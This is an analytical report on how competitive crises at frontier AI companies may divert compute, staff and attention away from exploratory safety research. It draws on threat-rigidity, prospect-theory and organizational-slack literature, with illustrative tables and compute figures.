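# How competitive crises inside AI companies affect exploratory safety research

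## What does it mean for a competitive crisis to squeeze safety research?

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems also employ people to study how those systems might go wrong and how to prevent it. Some of this safety work has to finish before a model goes on sale. The rest has no such deadline, and researchers pursue a question for months or years without knowing whether they will find an answer or whether any product will need it. The claim here is that this open-ended work suffers when a company's leaders believe a rival is overtaking them and focus the organization on its main product. The claim is plausible, but it combines several smaller claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

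A frontier AI company builds the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, counts OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta as the best-resourced of these developers. They all depend on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models.

### What a company has to divide

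Compute is the easiest resource to describe in numbers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides it into shares for research that makes models more capable (*x*), research that makes them safer (*s*), and service to customers (*i*). Because *x* + *s* + *i* = 1, a larger share for one use leaves less for the other two. Anthropic described its compute similarly when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The company said it directs "a single, fungible pool" among research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand had historically exceeded capacity. The pool is not perfectly fungible, however. Gan notes that Anthropic also warned investors it could be left with infrastructure that suits it poorly if its needs change.

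The split can change a lot in a year. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute in 2024, $1.8 billion on running models for users, and $1 billion on research compute, a cost it spread over several years, according to press reports that Epoch AI relied on. In 2025, Epoch AI estimates, research and development used only about half of OpenAI's compute, and the rest went to serving users. The final training run of a released model is a small part of research and development. Companies at the frontier have many plausible directions to explore and, as Epoch AI explains, spend heavily on experiments to learn which ideas work. So a safety researcher who wants compute competes with customers and with other researchers, many of whom have speculative projects of their own.

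Staff are harder to move than chips, since a specialist in one field may take months to become useful in another. Leaders' attention is even scarcer, so a research group can keep its whole budget and still stall because nobody senior has time to approve its next project or settle a dispute over who gets the chips.

Companies also limit what their researchers may publish. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that developers keep much of what they know about their systems proprietary, and that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share their risk assessments. A safety paper can reveal how a company trains its models, so a company that fears a rival has a reason to hold the paper back even if it has not cut the research behind it. To outsiders, withholding the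 paper looks the same as cutting the research.

### Exploratory research and applied work

In this report, exploratory safety research means open-ended research on making AI systems safe, whose results are uncertain and which isn't tied to a particular release. Applied safety work means the testing, safeguards and monitoring that a company needs to release or run a particular model.

The first edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), gives examples of both. One exploratory problem is scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system on tasks that the human supervisor could neither do nor check. Researchers have tried having a model debate itself over the right answer while a human judges. By January 2025, this method had improved the training incentive on a simple reading task and given mixed results on others such as mathematics, but it had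 not been used to train general-purpose systems. A second example is interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's internal computations. Researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to people, places or errors in code, but at that time it was still unclear whether these methods gave a useful and reliable way to change a model's behavior. A more distant prospect is "safe-by-design" AI, in which a verifier would check each proposed action against a model of the world and block those that lead to bad outcomes. Nobody had yet produced a practically useful guarantee of that kind for a general-purpose system.

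Applied work includes red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, and adversarial training, in which developers collect successful attacks and train the model to withstand them. It also includes evaluations for dangerous capabilities, which test, for instance, whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Bengio and colleagues note that companies partly rely on these evaluations when they decide whether to release a model. Late evaluations may therefore delay a launch.

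Companies make a similar distinction themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework, in which Amazon asserts that robust safeguards exist today and separately lists its efforts to develop new ones. Those efforts include grants for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The grants go to universities, so a count of Amazon's own safety staff would not include the people doing that research.

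Much safety research falls near the line between exploratory and applied work. Red-teaming can be open-ended, with no goal except to discover new kinds of risk. An interpretability method may begin as a curiosity and end up as a monitor on a commercial product, at which point its inventors are doing applied work. Gan stresses that the line between safety and capability research is also hard to police, because legitimate safety research can make models more capable. The most workable rule is to sort projects by purpose and deadline rather than topic, though careful people would still sort some of them differently.

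An older literature on organizations gives a reason to expect these two kinds of work to fare differently. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, separated exploration, the search for new possibilities, from exploitation, the refinement and use of what an organization already knows. An organization needs both, and they compete for scarce resources. March argued that returns from exploration are less certain than returns from exploitation, further off in time, and more distant from the part of the organization that acts. Basic research differs from product development in the same ways. Exploitation gives quick, clear feedback, so organizations get better at it faster, which makes further exploitation still more attractive.

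On this account, applied safety work counts as exploitation because it uses known methods on a known model, and a launch manager notices at once if it is missing. Exploratory work can decline without anyone deciding against it. According to March, many choices between exploration and exploitation are built into incentive systems and "the ways in which targets are set and changed". A safety team that must report progress every quarter will drift towards projects that can show results that quickly.

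March was writing about organizations in general, though, and the drift he described should gradually reduce exploratory research even without a crisis.

### The links in the claim

A competitive crisis is a period in which a company's leaders say or act as if a rival threatens its position. The usual internal name is "code red", the phrase OpenAI used in December 2025. For such a crisis to squeeze exploratory safety research, five things have to happen:

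1. A rival advances, by releasing a better model, say, or by taking customers.
2. Leaders perceive a threat. They may miss a real one, or announce an emergency over a small one because they want people to work harder.
3. Attention and control narrow, a tendency that organizational researchers call threat rigidity. This is far from certain. March recounts a line of theory in which a company that falls below its target searches *more* widely for alternatives.
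4. Resources move. Leaders may give a stirring speech and reassign hardly anyone, or the company may have enough slack, meaning spare money, time or compute, to meet the emergency without taking anything from research.
5. Exploratory safety research loses more than other work does.

If leaders respond to a rival's advance by moving compute from research to customers, safety research won't necessarily shrink. People who argue that it will tend to skip the steps in between, and the step from less research compute to less safety research gets the least scrutiny. Gan's identity requires only that *x* + *s* falls when *i* rises, so capability research could absorb the whole cut. There is some reason to expect this, since safety uses so little compute. Gan reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6% of its research compute went to safety. If the company had closed all of that work and given the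 compute to its other researchers, they would have gained roughly 6.4%. Leaders who need a lot of compute quickly will have to find most of it elsewhere.

The same figure supports a more pessimistic reading, because a small program that brings in no revenue has few defenders in a budget meeting. We can't tell from the figure alone which reading is right.

A crisis that disadvantages safety research in particular would set it back more than other research with the same time horizon. If a company in crisis instead postpones its advertising plans, long-range capability projects and exploratory safety research equally, safety researchers still lose something real, but the cause is a general retreat from long-term work.

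### A sudden crisis and steady competition

Most writing about competition and AI safety concerns constant pressure. Bengio gives the standard economic argument. A leading model costs a great deal to develop but very little to supply to one more user. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was estimated to cost $40 million to train and a few cents per query to run. Markets with such costs can come to be dominated by one company, so a developer that could take the lead by skimping on tests has a strong incentive to do so. However, a company that releases a risky model may lose its users' trust, which could make safety profitable in the longer term.

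Steady competition and March's drift can shrink exploratory research without any specific event to set them off. A crisis has a date, so the claim that it squeezes research is narrower and requires something to change after the alarm that was not already changing before it. If a company's exploratory research was shrinking by a tenth each year and kept shrinking at that rate after its leaders declared an emergency, the slower pressures might be to blame, but the emergency added nothing. The distinction also matters in practice, because a temporary rule that protects research for three months could help against a sudden reallocation but would do little against ten years of slow erosion.

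### When a growing group is also a shrinking one

"Less safety research" can mean that fewer people do it, or that they make up a smaller share of the company's staff. If a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 employees while its safety group grows from 50 to 80, the group has grown by 60%, but its share of the company has fallen from 5% to about 2.7%. The group would have needed 150 people to keep its original share.

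A spokesperson and a critic could each accurately cite one of those figures, but neither figure shows what happened to exploratory research. Suppose 30 of the original 50 people did exploratory work and 20 did applied work. The company then launches products more often, assigns all 30 new positions to testing and monitoring, and moves 10 exploratory researchers to help with that work.

| | Before | After |
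|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Safety group | 50 (5%) | 80 (2.7%) |
| Applied safety work | 20 (2%) | 60 (2%) |
| Exploratory safety research | 30 (3%) | 20 (0.7%) |

Applied work has tripled, as has the company, while exploratory research has lost a third of its people even though the group as a whole grew. The true loss could be larger, since the 20 who remain may spend half their time on launches, which would leave the equivalent of 10. It could also be smaller if the 10 who moved had developed a method that now works well enough to use on real products, because successful exploration is supposed to lead to such transfers.

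Another weakness of shares is that they depend on the denominator. Much of the company's growth may have been in sales and customer support. If its research staff grew only from 400 to 700, safety's share of research staff fell from 12.5% to 11.4%, a much smaller decline than the drop from 5% to 2.7% of all staff.

The gap between shares and amounts is wider for compute, because the total grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025. A safety team whose share halved over such a year would still finish with twice the compute it had at the start. But it could still be worse off if experiments on the models it studies came to need more than twice as much compute. An absolute cut in exploratory work soon after an alarm is therefore the clearest evidence of a squeeze. A falling share is weaker evidence, and it is almost useless unless we know what else the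 company was hiring for.

### What nobody has measured

Outsiders can rarely fill in a table like the one above for a real company. In January 2025, Bengio described direct studies of safety investment in the AI market as "currently lacking". The case that competition discourages such investment rested on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

The February 2026 edition's discussion of competition does not repeat that sentence, but it also describes no direct study. Bengio and colleagues write that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages", and that delaying a release for more tests risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though evidence on how well these work in the long run is limited. These points concern safety effort as a whole and do not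 distinguish exploratory research from applied work, or a crisis from a normal period.

A squeeze is hard to measure partly because companies may not have the numbers themselves. Anthropic told investors that it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan points out that the company's 6% estimate relies on best-effort labels for a single week. To detect a squeeze, someone would have to apply the same labels before and after an alarm, and split the safety portion into exploratory and applied work.

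## Why would an organization under threat narrow its attention?

Without figures like these, the main reason to expect a squeeze is research on other kinds of organization. Much of that research goes back to the theory of threat rigidity, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton set out in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They argued that people, groups and organizations under threat take in less information and concentrate control, and that both changes push them towards what they already know how to do.

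A threat in this theory is an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests, as summarized in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing* (Amabile and Conti, 1999). Because the definition depends on what people perceive, a rival's launch can put an AI company's leaders under threat before the company loses any customers.

### From one person's stress to a company's decisions

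For individuals, the argument draws on laboratory research on stress, including Easterbrook's hypothesis that stress or strong emotion reduces how much information a person can process at once. Attention then goes to the most prominent cues at the expense of peripheral ones, according to Loterre's *Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis*, an entry in a French scientific vocabulary. The head of an AI company under stress might therefore focus on a rival's benchmark scores and give less attention to a researcher's worry about how models will behave in three years.

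Groups are less predictable. If members blame the threat on something outside the group and think they can beat it, the theory predicts that they will rally behind their existing leaders, press each other to agree, and ignore proposals that don't fit the consensus. If they blame the group's own failings or expect to lose, it predicts that leaders will lose influence and members will dissent openly. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of the 1981 paper for people who work on team culture, says readers usually forget this second prediction. In a "code red", staff who think their company fell behind through bad management may therefore argue or leave instead of rallying behind its leaders.

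In an organization under threat, messages pile up faster than managers can handle them, so managers simplify what they pass on and rely on what they already know. Senior leaders take back decisions they used to delegate, add formal procedures and conserve resources. Staw and colleagues called this combination a "mechanistic shift".

Leaders then favor familiar responses because they hear about fewer alternatives, and a group of three is less likely than a group of thirty to include someone who knows enough about an unusual option to argue for it. They repeat what worked last time and what everyone knows how to carry out. At an AI company, that probably means training a stronger model and getting it to users sooner. Exploratory safety research is vulnerable in such a company for the reasons March gave, and also because its projects often depend on a middle manager's freedom to approve them.

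Leaders may concentrate control even when they intend to share it. *The Fury Beneath the Morphing* (Fitzsimons, Petriglieri and Petriglieri, 2025) follows a firm whose leaders tried to organize collaboratively after a drop in performance. The researchers concluded that the effort concealed an unconscious attempt to avoid anxiety and strengthened the established leaders. The study covers only one firm, and its conclusion depends on how the researchers interpreted unconscious motives, but it is a reason to be cautious about a company's own account of how it responded to a crisis.

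### When rigidity is the right response

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton thought rigidity could raise an organization's chances of survival or of extinction, depending on the change it faced. When conditions change a little at a time, a response that worked before may well work again, and an organization loses nothing by repeating it promptly. But old lessons no longer apply after a radical change, and following them makes the threat worse. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) point out that the term later became pejorative, which Staw and colleagues clearly did not intend.

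A rival's better model could be either sort of change. If the rival used a known method with more compute, it makes sense for a company to concentrate on doing the same. If the rival found a new way to train models, the company needs some of the open-ended capability research that it is tempted to cut. But under the theory, a response succeeds if the organization survives, and a company can survive while leaving important safety questions unanswered.

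Staw and colleagues based their 1981 paper on earlier studies of individual stress, group conformity and organizations in crisis, and reported no new data. They warned that these studies used overlapping but not equivalent ideas of threat and control, which made their own conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Psych Safety adds that the evidence on individuals comes largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Others still had to test the claim that a company under threat behaves like a person under stress.

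### Creativity in a shrinking company

Amabile and Conti studied inventive work at an electronics company with more than 30,000 employees before, during and after a round of job cuts. They first surveyed staff in January 1993. About four months later, the company's chairman announced a restructuring that would cut 12–15% of the workforce, because profits had been disappointing and the company's main market had shifted radically. The researchers repeated the questionnaire in July 1994, when the company had made about 60% of the cuts, in December 1994, as the cuts ended, and in May 1995. They drew a new random sample each time, and 754 people took part in all.

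Respondents rated statements about their work from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true). The averages below include creativity and some of the conditions thought to support or obstruct it.

| | Jan 1993 | Jul 1994 | Dec 1994 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity of the work | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Encouragement from the organization | 2.58 | 2.24 | 2.35 | 2.47 |
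| Challenging work | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Freedom | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.80 | 2.97 |
| Sufficient resources | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.89 |
| Organizational impediments | 2.25 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 2.18 |

The first drop in creativity, 0.38 points, is a little over half a standard deviation, which is large for a survey of this kind. Five months after the cuts ended, creativity was still significantly below its starting level, but productivity no longer was. By then staff also rated their freedom and resources slightly higher than before the crisis. If the same happened at an AI company, anyone who counted its researchers and their compute would conclude that it had fully recovered, even though its research was still worse than before.

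The company's records give some support to the survey. Between the year the downsizing started and the year it ended, the workforce shrank by 15%, while invention disclosures, the first reports that employees file on a possible invention, fell by 24%, or about 11% per employee. Patent applications fell by only 12%, but they take a long time to prepare, so any decline would appear later. Amabile and Conti could get records for only those two years and called them no more than suggestive.

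Uncertainty seemed to hurt creativity. People who expected further cuts in their department, or whose working group had broken up, reported less creative work. How much their department had already shrunk made no significant difference. Once the researchers controlled for the quality of the work environment, none of their measures of downsizing still predicted creativity, which suggests that the cuts reduced creativity by making the work environment worse.

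The study has serious limits as a test of threat rigidity. The three downsizing measures together explained only 4% of the variation in creativity scores. Response rates after the announcement were between 29% and 37%, and the layoffs and resignations changed who was there to respond. Amabile and Conti also didn't measure whether control became more centralized. They proposed that centralization would reduce people's sense of freedom and that restricted information would reduce encouragement, but left both links for others to test. The scores moved in the directions threat rigidity predicts, but fear of job loss could have had the same effect.

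That last problem makes it hard to apply the result to AI companies, which have often declared emergencies while hiring. Their researchers may have little fear of unemployment. The finding about broken working groups applies better, since a company can dissolve a team and reassign its members without firing anyone.

### Newspapers that spent more and changed little

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) is closer to the case of an AI company, because the threat came from a new technology and the companies had money to respond. It draws on detailed field studies of newspapers deciding how to respond to the internet. It distinguishes resource rigidity, the failure to change where an organization invests, from routine rigidity, the failure to change how it uses those investments. Earlier writers had lumped the two together as inertia.

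Once newspaper executives saw the internet as a serious threat, they committed money to online ventures that they had been slow to fund, but their organizations' routines became more rigid. Authority over the ventures moved up the hierarchy, and managers experimented less and concentrated on the resources they already had. Newspapers therefore spent heavily on websites that largely reproduced the printed paper. Routines became more flexible where outsiders influenced the response and where the online venture had its own organization, so that its managers could treat the internet as an opportunity.

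Field cases like these can show how a pattern comes about but not how common it is. Still, Gilbert's distinction explains how a company can respond to a threat by spending much more on a much narrower range of work. A larger research budget after an alarm therefore doesn't establish that the company is exploring more.

### Why losing can make people bolder

Several respected theories suggest the opposite. The best known is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, avoiding risk when they expect to gain and seeking it when they expect to lose. In one of their experiments, 80% of respondents preferred a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000.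 The gamble had a larger expected loss, 3,200, but offered a chance of losing nothing.

Leaders of a fast-growing company can still see themselves as losing if they use the company's former lead as their reference point. Prospect theory suggests that they will then take risks that are unlikely to succeed for a chance to regain that lead.

*Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that rivalry increased risk-taking, contrary to the threat-rigidity prediction that people facing a rival would choose conservative and familiar strategies. The title refers to a play in American football in which a team risks losing the ball instead of kicking it away. The result is evidence against the view that competition simply makes people cautious, although deciding on one play is very different from dividing a research budget.

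Richard Cyert and James March gave a different account in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). When an organization's performance falls below a target it has set, its members begin a "problemistic search" for a solution. They look first near the symptom and near what the organization already does. If sales fall, for example, they examine the sales department. They look further only if that fails, so a moderate shortfall produces minor repairs, while a persistent one can lead the organization to try something new.

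Cyert and March added that when an organization finds no solution nearby, it tends to look next at the parts of itself that are easiest to change. These include departments with little power and activities whose contribution to the main goals is hard to calculate. Research was one of their examples, and exploratory safety research fits the description well. If they are right, it might keep its staff through the first weeks of a crisis and lose people later, when the obvious remedies have failed.

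Managers describe risk in ways that no single rule captures. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (March and Shapira, 1987) found that executives take risks very differently from the textbook process of weighing the average outcome against how much outcomes vary. The executives interviewed agreed that missing a target justifies more risk, much as prospect theory predicts. But they also thought risk was more justified when they had enough assets to be confident that they were not losing control of the company's future, and they distinguished taking an informed risk from gambling.

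March and Shapira explained this by what managers focus on, and they formalized the idea in 1992. Managers who focus on a performance target take more risk the further the organization falls below it, while managers who focus on survival take less risk as failure gets closer. Suppose a company wants half of a market, holds 40%, and would go bankrupt at 10%. If its share falls to 20%, leaders who focus on the target will take more risk than before, but leaders who focus on avoiding bankruptcy will protect what is left. Two companies in the same position could therefore do opposite things, and so could one company in successive months if its leaders' focus shifted.

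### Losing resources and losing control

Prospect theory and threat rigidity may describe different threats. *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) argues that prospect theory applies to the loss of tangible resources such as money, and threat rigidity to the loss of control. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents knew the odds and the stakes, whereas people in the crises that the 1981 threat-rigidity paper drew on couldn't predict what a given action would lead to. People who don't understand how their actions affect the outcome keep to their routines because they can still control those.

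George and colleagues illustrate the difference with cases from earlier research. A university that might lose funding adopted new ways of budgeting. Activist organizations that stood to lose control adopted the structures and procedures that their supporters expected.

In the studies that George and colleagues reviewed, managers' ratings of the two kinds of threat correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so the two ratings shared 25–31% of their variation (the square of the correlation). Managers therefore often see one kind of threat without the other, but the two overlap enough that many real crises will involve both.

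*Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities* (Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber, 2001) compared a model in which threats and opportunities lead directly to different actions with one in which the organization's own characteristics alter the response. Threats had the effects that the earlier literature predicted, both directly and in combination with organizational characteristics, but opportunities did not. The results support both threat rigidity and prospect theory, each for a different kind of threat, and count against the idea that opportunities simply have the reverse effects.

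An AI company that loses subscribers to a rival faces a loss of resources, and also a loss of control if its researchers can't work out how the rival trained its model. George and colleagues expect decision makers who are unsure which kind of threat they face to respond to both at once, with a mix of substantive and symbolic actions that have little connection to each other. They also accept that under extreme loss and uncertainty, prospect theory predicts much the same as threat rigidity, so even desperate leaders won't necessarily gamble.

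### A popular theory with few tests

Researchers have cited threat rigidity far more often than they have tested it. *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than four decades of work and found that scholars had often departed from the theory's assumptions and core arguments and had done little to develop it. The paper calls for clearer definitions of which threats cause rigidity, more attention to the conditions under which it occurs, and methods that can follow its effects over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Before applying the theory to an AI company, someone would most need to know whether a rival's product is the kind of threat that causes rigidity, under what conditions it does so, and how the effects on one kind of research develop over the following months.

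An earlier critique, *Threat Rigidity* (Martins, 2017), notes that attempts to confirm the theory were few and their results mixed. Martins also finds that the "familiar response" can mean either continuing current behavior or returning to something the organization did before. At an AI company these can conflict. If exploratory safety research is well established, continuing current behavior would preserve it, but returning to the methods behind the company's early successes could mean abandoning it. Supporters of the theory could claim either result as confirmation unless they said beforehand which one they expected.

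Some recent experiments on individuals contradict the theory. In a learning task from Laycock's doctoral thesis, participants under threat performed worse and took longer to improve, but they were less likely to persist with the same choice. They also responded more to short-term rewards. In a second task, with uncertain and changing rewards, people under threat learned faster from feedback and relied more on their current beliefs. Laycock interprets the results as evidence against threat rigidity, which seems right as far as persistence is concerned. But leaders who follow the latest feedback will still have trouble supporting an exploratory project that gives them none for a year.

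In *Managerial autism*, Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues (2012) applied the theory to Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010, and observed that they experienced internal stress largely independent of outside events. Frontier AI companies have also grown very fast. If one of them centralizes its decisions in the month after a rival's launch, the cause may be that its staff has doubled in a year.

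Rigidity is also not inevitable. *Reexamining threat rigidity* (Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede, 2009) argues that practices from aircrew training and from organizations that run dangerous operations reliably can make crisis responses more flexible. A company that used such practices might get through a crisis without narrowing its attention much, and one with ample spare resources might be able to handle the emergency and continue the research.

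### What an AI company might do

A threatened company can take more risk while exploring fewer directions, so asking whether it becomes bolder or more cautious is a poor test of these theories. Suppose a company divides 100 units of research compute equally among 20 projects. After a rival's launch, its leaders close 12 of them and put the 60 units into one training run that uses an unproven method. The company is now taking more risk, because its future depends far more on a single uncertain result, but it is pursuing nine projects instead of 20.

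If two of the original projects were exploratory safety research and the leaders chose the 12 closures at random, they would close 1.2 of the two on average. Losing one safety project, or even both, would therefore not show that leaders had singled out safety. These theories apply to safety research only through the features it shares with other long-term research.

| Account | New capability projects | Exploratory safety research |
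|---|---|---|
| Threat rigidity | More work on familiar methods, with decisions made at the top | Loses attention and approvals, and perhaps staff |
| Gilbert's two kinds of inertia | More money, spent in familiar ways | Could lose out even while the total budget grows |
| Prospect theory | Large gambles that might recover the lead | No direct prediction; loses if the gambles need its compute |
| Problemistic search | Repairs close to the product first, and new ideas if those fail | Vulnerable later, once the search for remedies widens; could gain if the missed target concerns safety |
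| March and Shapira, attention on the target | More risk the further behind the company is | Loses if leaders think it won't help them catch up |
| March and Shapira, attention on survival | Less risk as failure comes closer | Loses if leaders see it as a cost they can postpone |

Bold capability projects and a decline in exploratory safety research can therefore occur together. Prospect theory predicts bold projects, as does March and Shapira's account when leaders focus on the target. Threat rigidity, and March and Shapira's account when leaders focus on survival, suggest more cautious ones. If an AI company announces a daring new model during a "code red", that neither confirms nor refutes the idea that its attention has narrowed. Threat rigidity would be unfalsifiable if both caution and daring counted as support for it.

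The theory is easier to test on the two changes that Staw and colleagues started from. If it holds, a company should have fewer separate lines of research some months after an alarm than before it, and researchers should need approval from more senior people to start a new one. If junior researchers can still start unusual projects without approval and get compute for them, threat rigidity is wrong about that company, even if its leaders sound frightened.

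## Does spare capacity protect exploratory research?

Two companies can respond differently to the same bad news about a rival because one has people, money or chips to spare. Researchers use the term "organizational slack" for resources beyond what an organization's current operations need. If companies can use slack to handle an emergency, a competitive crisis should take resources from exploratory safety research mainly at companies with little slack.

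### Why spare resources pay for uncertain projects

Cyert and March defined slack as the difference between an organization's total resources and the payments it must make to keep the people it depends on. A company has slack if it pays its staff more than it would take to keep them, charges customers less than they would accept, or lets departments grow without checking what they earn. Slack builds up in good years without anyone having to plan it, and in bad years the company can take some of it back before it cuts anything it needs.

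Slack also funds work that nobody would approve if money were tight. Suppose an interpretability project costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of preventing a failure that would cost the company $20 million. The expected benefit is $1 million, half the cost, so a company that judged projects strictly by return would reject it. But the 5% and the $20 million are little better than guesses, and the calculation leaves out any benefit to people outside the company. A head of research with slack can approve the project anyway because a good team believes in it, while one without slack has to take the $2 million from another team, which will object.

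Sometimes the spare resource is time. 3M credits the Post-it Note to its 1948 decision to let employees spend 15% of their paid time on side projects, and Google credits Gmail to its "20% rule", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *If You Cut Employees Some Slack, Will They Innovate?* Few companies have kept such programs for long. The success stories are the companies' own accounts, and they leave out the cost of side projects that led nowhere.

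### Free slack and absorbed slack

Researchers usually sort slack by how easily managers can redirect it. Unabsorbed slack is uncommitted, like cash in the bank or a rented chip that nobody is using. Absorbed slack is already part of operations, like a team with more engineers than its work requires. Potential slack is what the company could still raise by borrowing or selling shares. Managers can spend cash within days, but to recover absorbed slack they usually have to take people off their current work.

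To a product manager, exploratory safety research can itself look like absorbed slack, because it uses salaries and compute and this quarter's model would ship without it. A company with a few billion dollars in free cash might meet an emergency by renting chips and hiring contractors, and leave its researchers alone. When the free resources run out, its leaders will look for absorbed slack to recover, and the researchers are an obvious source. Slack therefore protects exploratory research only while the company has other resources that are easier to redirect.

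### From multinationals to shipyards

The best-known evidence on how slack affects innovation comes from Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* They surveyed 264 departments of two multinational corporations and found that innovation was highest at moderate levels of slack and lower at both extremes. They proposed that slack lets people experiment more but also weakens discipline, so managers keep bad projects going. On this account, adding slack helps a department that has little, because the extra experiments outweigh the lost discipline, but harms one that already has a lot.

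Two companies provide limited evidence for a general rule, and causation may run the other way, since an inventive department may persuade its managers to give it spare resources. Studying departments is still useful here, because a company can have plenty of slack on average while its safety group has none.

Henrich Greve collected data on the facilities, production, investment and innovations of Japan's postwar shipbuilders for the research project *Investment and Innovation* (1998). *A behavioral theory of R&D expenditures and innovations* (Greve, 2003) tested a related idea, using shipbuilding data to separate two reasons firms spend on research. Poor performance sets off "problemistic search", and spare resources allow "slack search", which needs no particular problem to start it. As predicted, firms with more slack had higher R&D intensity (research spending relative to size). Firms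 that were performing well had lower R&D intensity and launched fewer innovations.

Good years therefore leave money to spare for research but remove the worry that would have made managers look for something new. This is evidence that when a rival overtakes an AI company, the disappointing performance would push research spending up rather than down, at least until losses use up the company's spare money.

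But R&D intensity covers every kind of research. Suppose a firm spends 60 on research to improve its products and 40 on open-ended projects. After a bad year it spends 90 and 20. Its research budget has risen from 100 to 110, while spending on open-ended projects has halved. The shipbuilding results are compatible with that outcome and with one in which both kinds of research grow.

Firms can also use spare money differently in good and bad conditions. Bradley, Shepherd and Wiklund (2017), in *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments*, followed 951 new manufacturing firms over nine years. Financial slack buffered firms against shocks in hostile, fast-changing environments, and gave them the flexibility to experiment in fast-changing environments with many opportunities. If an AI company's leaders come to see their market as hostile, they could stop funding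 experiments even when the company has as much cash as before, because they now want to keep it as insurance.

Research on company performance is less encouraging about slack. In their meta-analysis, *Slack Resources and Firm Performance*, Daniel, Lohrke and colleagues (2004) expected a stronger positive link between slack and performance in studies that measured slack some time before performance, since spare resources take time to produce results. They found no such difference for potential slack or for recoverable slack, which is roughly the absorbed kind. The timing matters because profits also create slack, so a link within a single year could mean only that good performance leaves a company with spare money.

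*Organizational slack*, an analysis of 529 Taiwanese high-technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped relationship between slack and performance, in which companies with moderate slack performed worst. This doesn't directly contradict Nohria and Gulati, who measured innovation, because a company with very little slack might be efficient and profitable but invent hardly anything. Still, the disagreement is a good reason not to assume that one curve fits every industry.

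### Spare money can shelter weak projects

Opponents of slack argue that it weakens the incentive to innovate and encourages wasteful spending on R&D, as Nohria and Gulati (1997) summarize in *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* This is a serious concern for exploratory safety research, which is more exposed to the problem than most work because feedback comes so slowly, and a poor line of work could continue until the money runs out.

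A crisis could then do some good by forcing leaders to choose among projects. That depends on whether they can tell weak projects from strong ones, which is hard for a small group of executives working to a deadline. They may close the projects that are hardest to explain in a meeting. Nohria and Gulati concluded that theorists and managers should ask how much slack is best instead of whether it is good or bad.

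A made-up curve illustrates why the amount matters. Let *s* stand for slack, and suppose that

innovation = 8*s* − *s*²

The first term is the gain from extra experiments. The second is the loss from weaker discipline, which grows faster as slack accumulates. The units are arbitrary.

| Slack (*s*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 0 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 7 | 0 |

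Innovation peaks when slack (*s*) is 4. A company that cuts its slack from 4 to 2 lowers its innovation from 16 to 12, while one that cuts from 7 to 4 raises it from 7 to 16. The second company gained from a larger cut, so we can't tell from the size of a cut whether it did harm.

The same cut does more damage when a company has less slack to begin with. Cutting slack from 4 to 2 lowers innovation by 4, but cutting it from 2 to 0 lowers innovation by 12. If an AI company declares a second emergency before it has recovered from the first, the second could therefore do far more damage, even if its leaders ask for no more than they did before. A fall in slack from 7 to 1 would be the hardest to notice from outside, because innovation is 7 at both levels. Yet the company would have gone from too much slack to almost none, and losing one more unit of slack would end innovation.

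The curve treats innovation as a single quantity, so it can hide losses in safety research. A company could move from 7 to 4 by closing its exploratory safety projects and still become more inventive overall. No one has measured where a frontier AI company sits on such a curve, so we can only look for signs that its resources are spare or fully used.

### Plenty of money, too few chips

Frontier AI companies' budgets have grown so fast that one might expect a lot of slack. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. OpenAI's has been growing about threefold from a higher base, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

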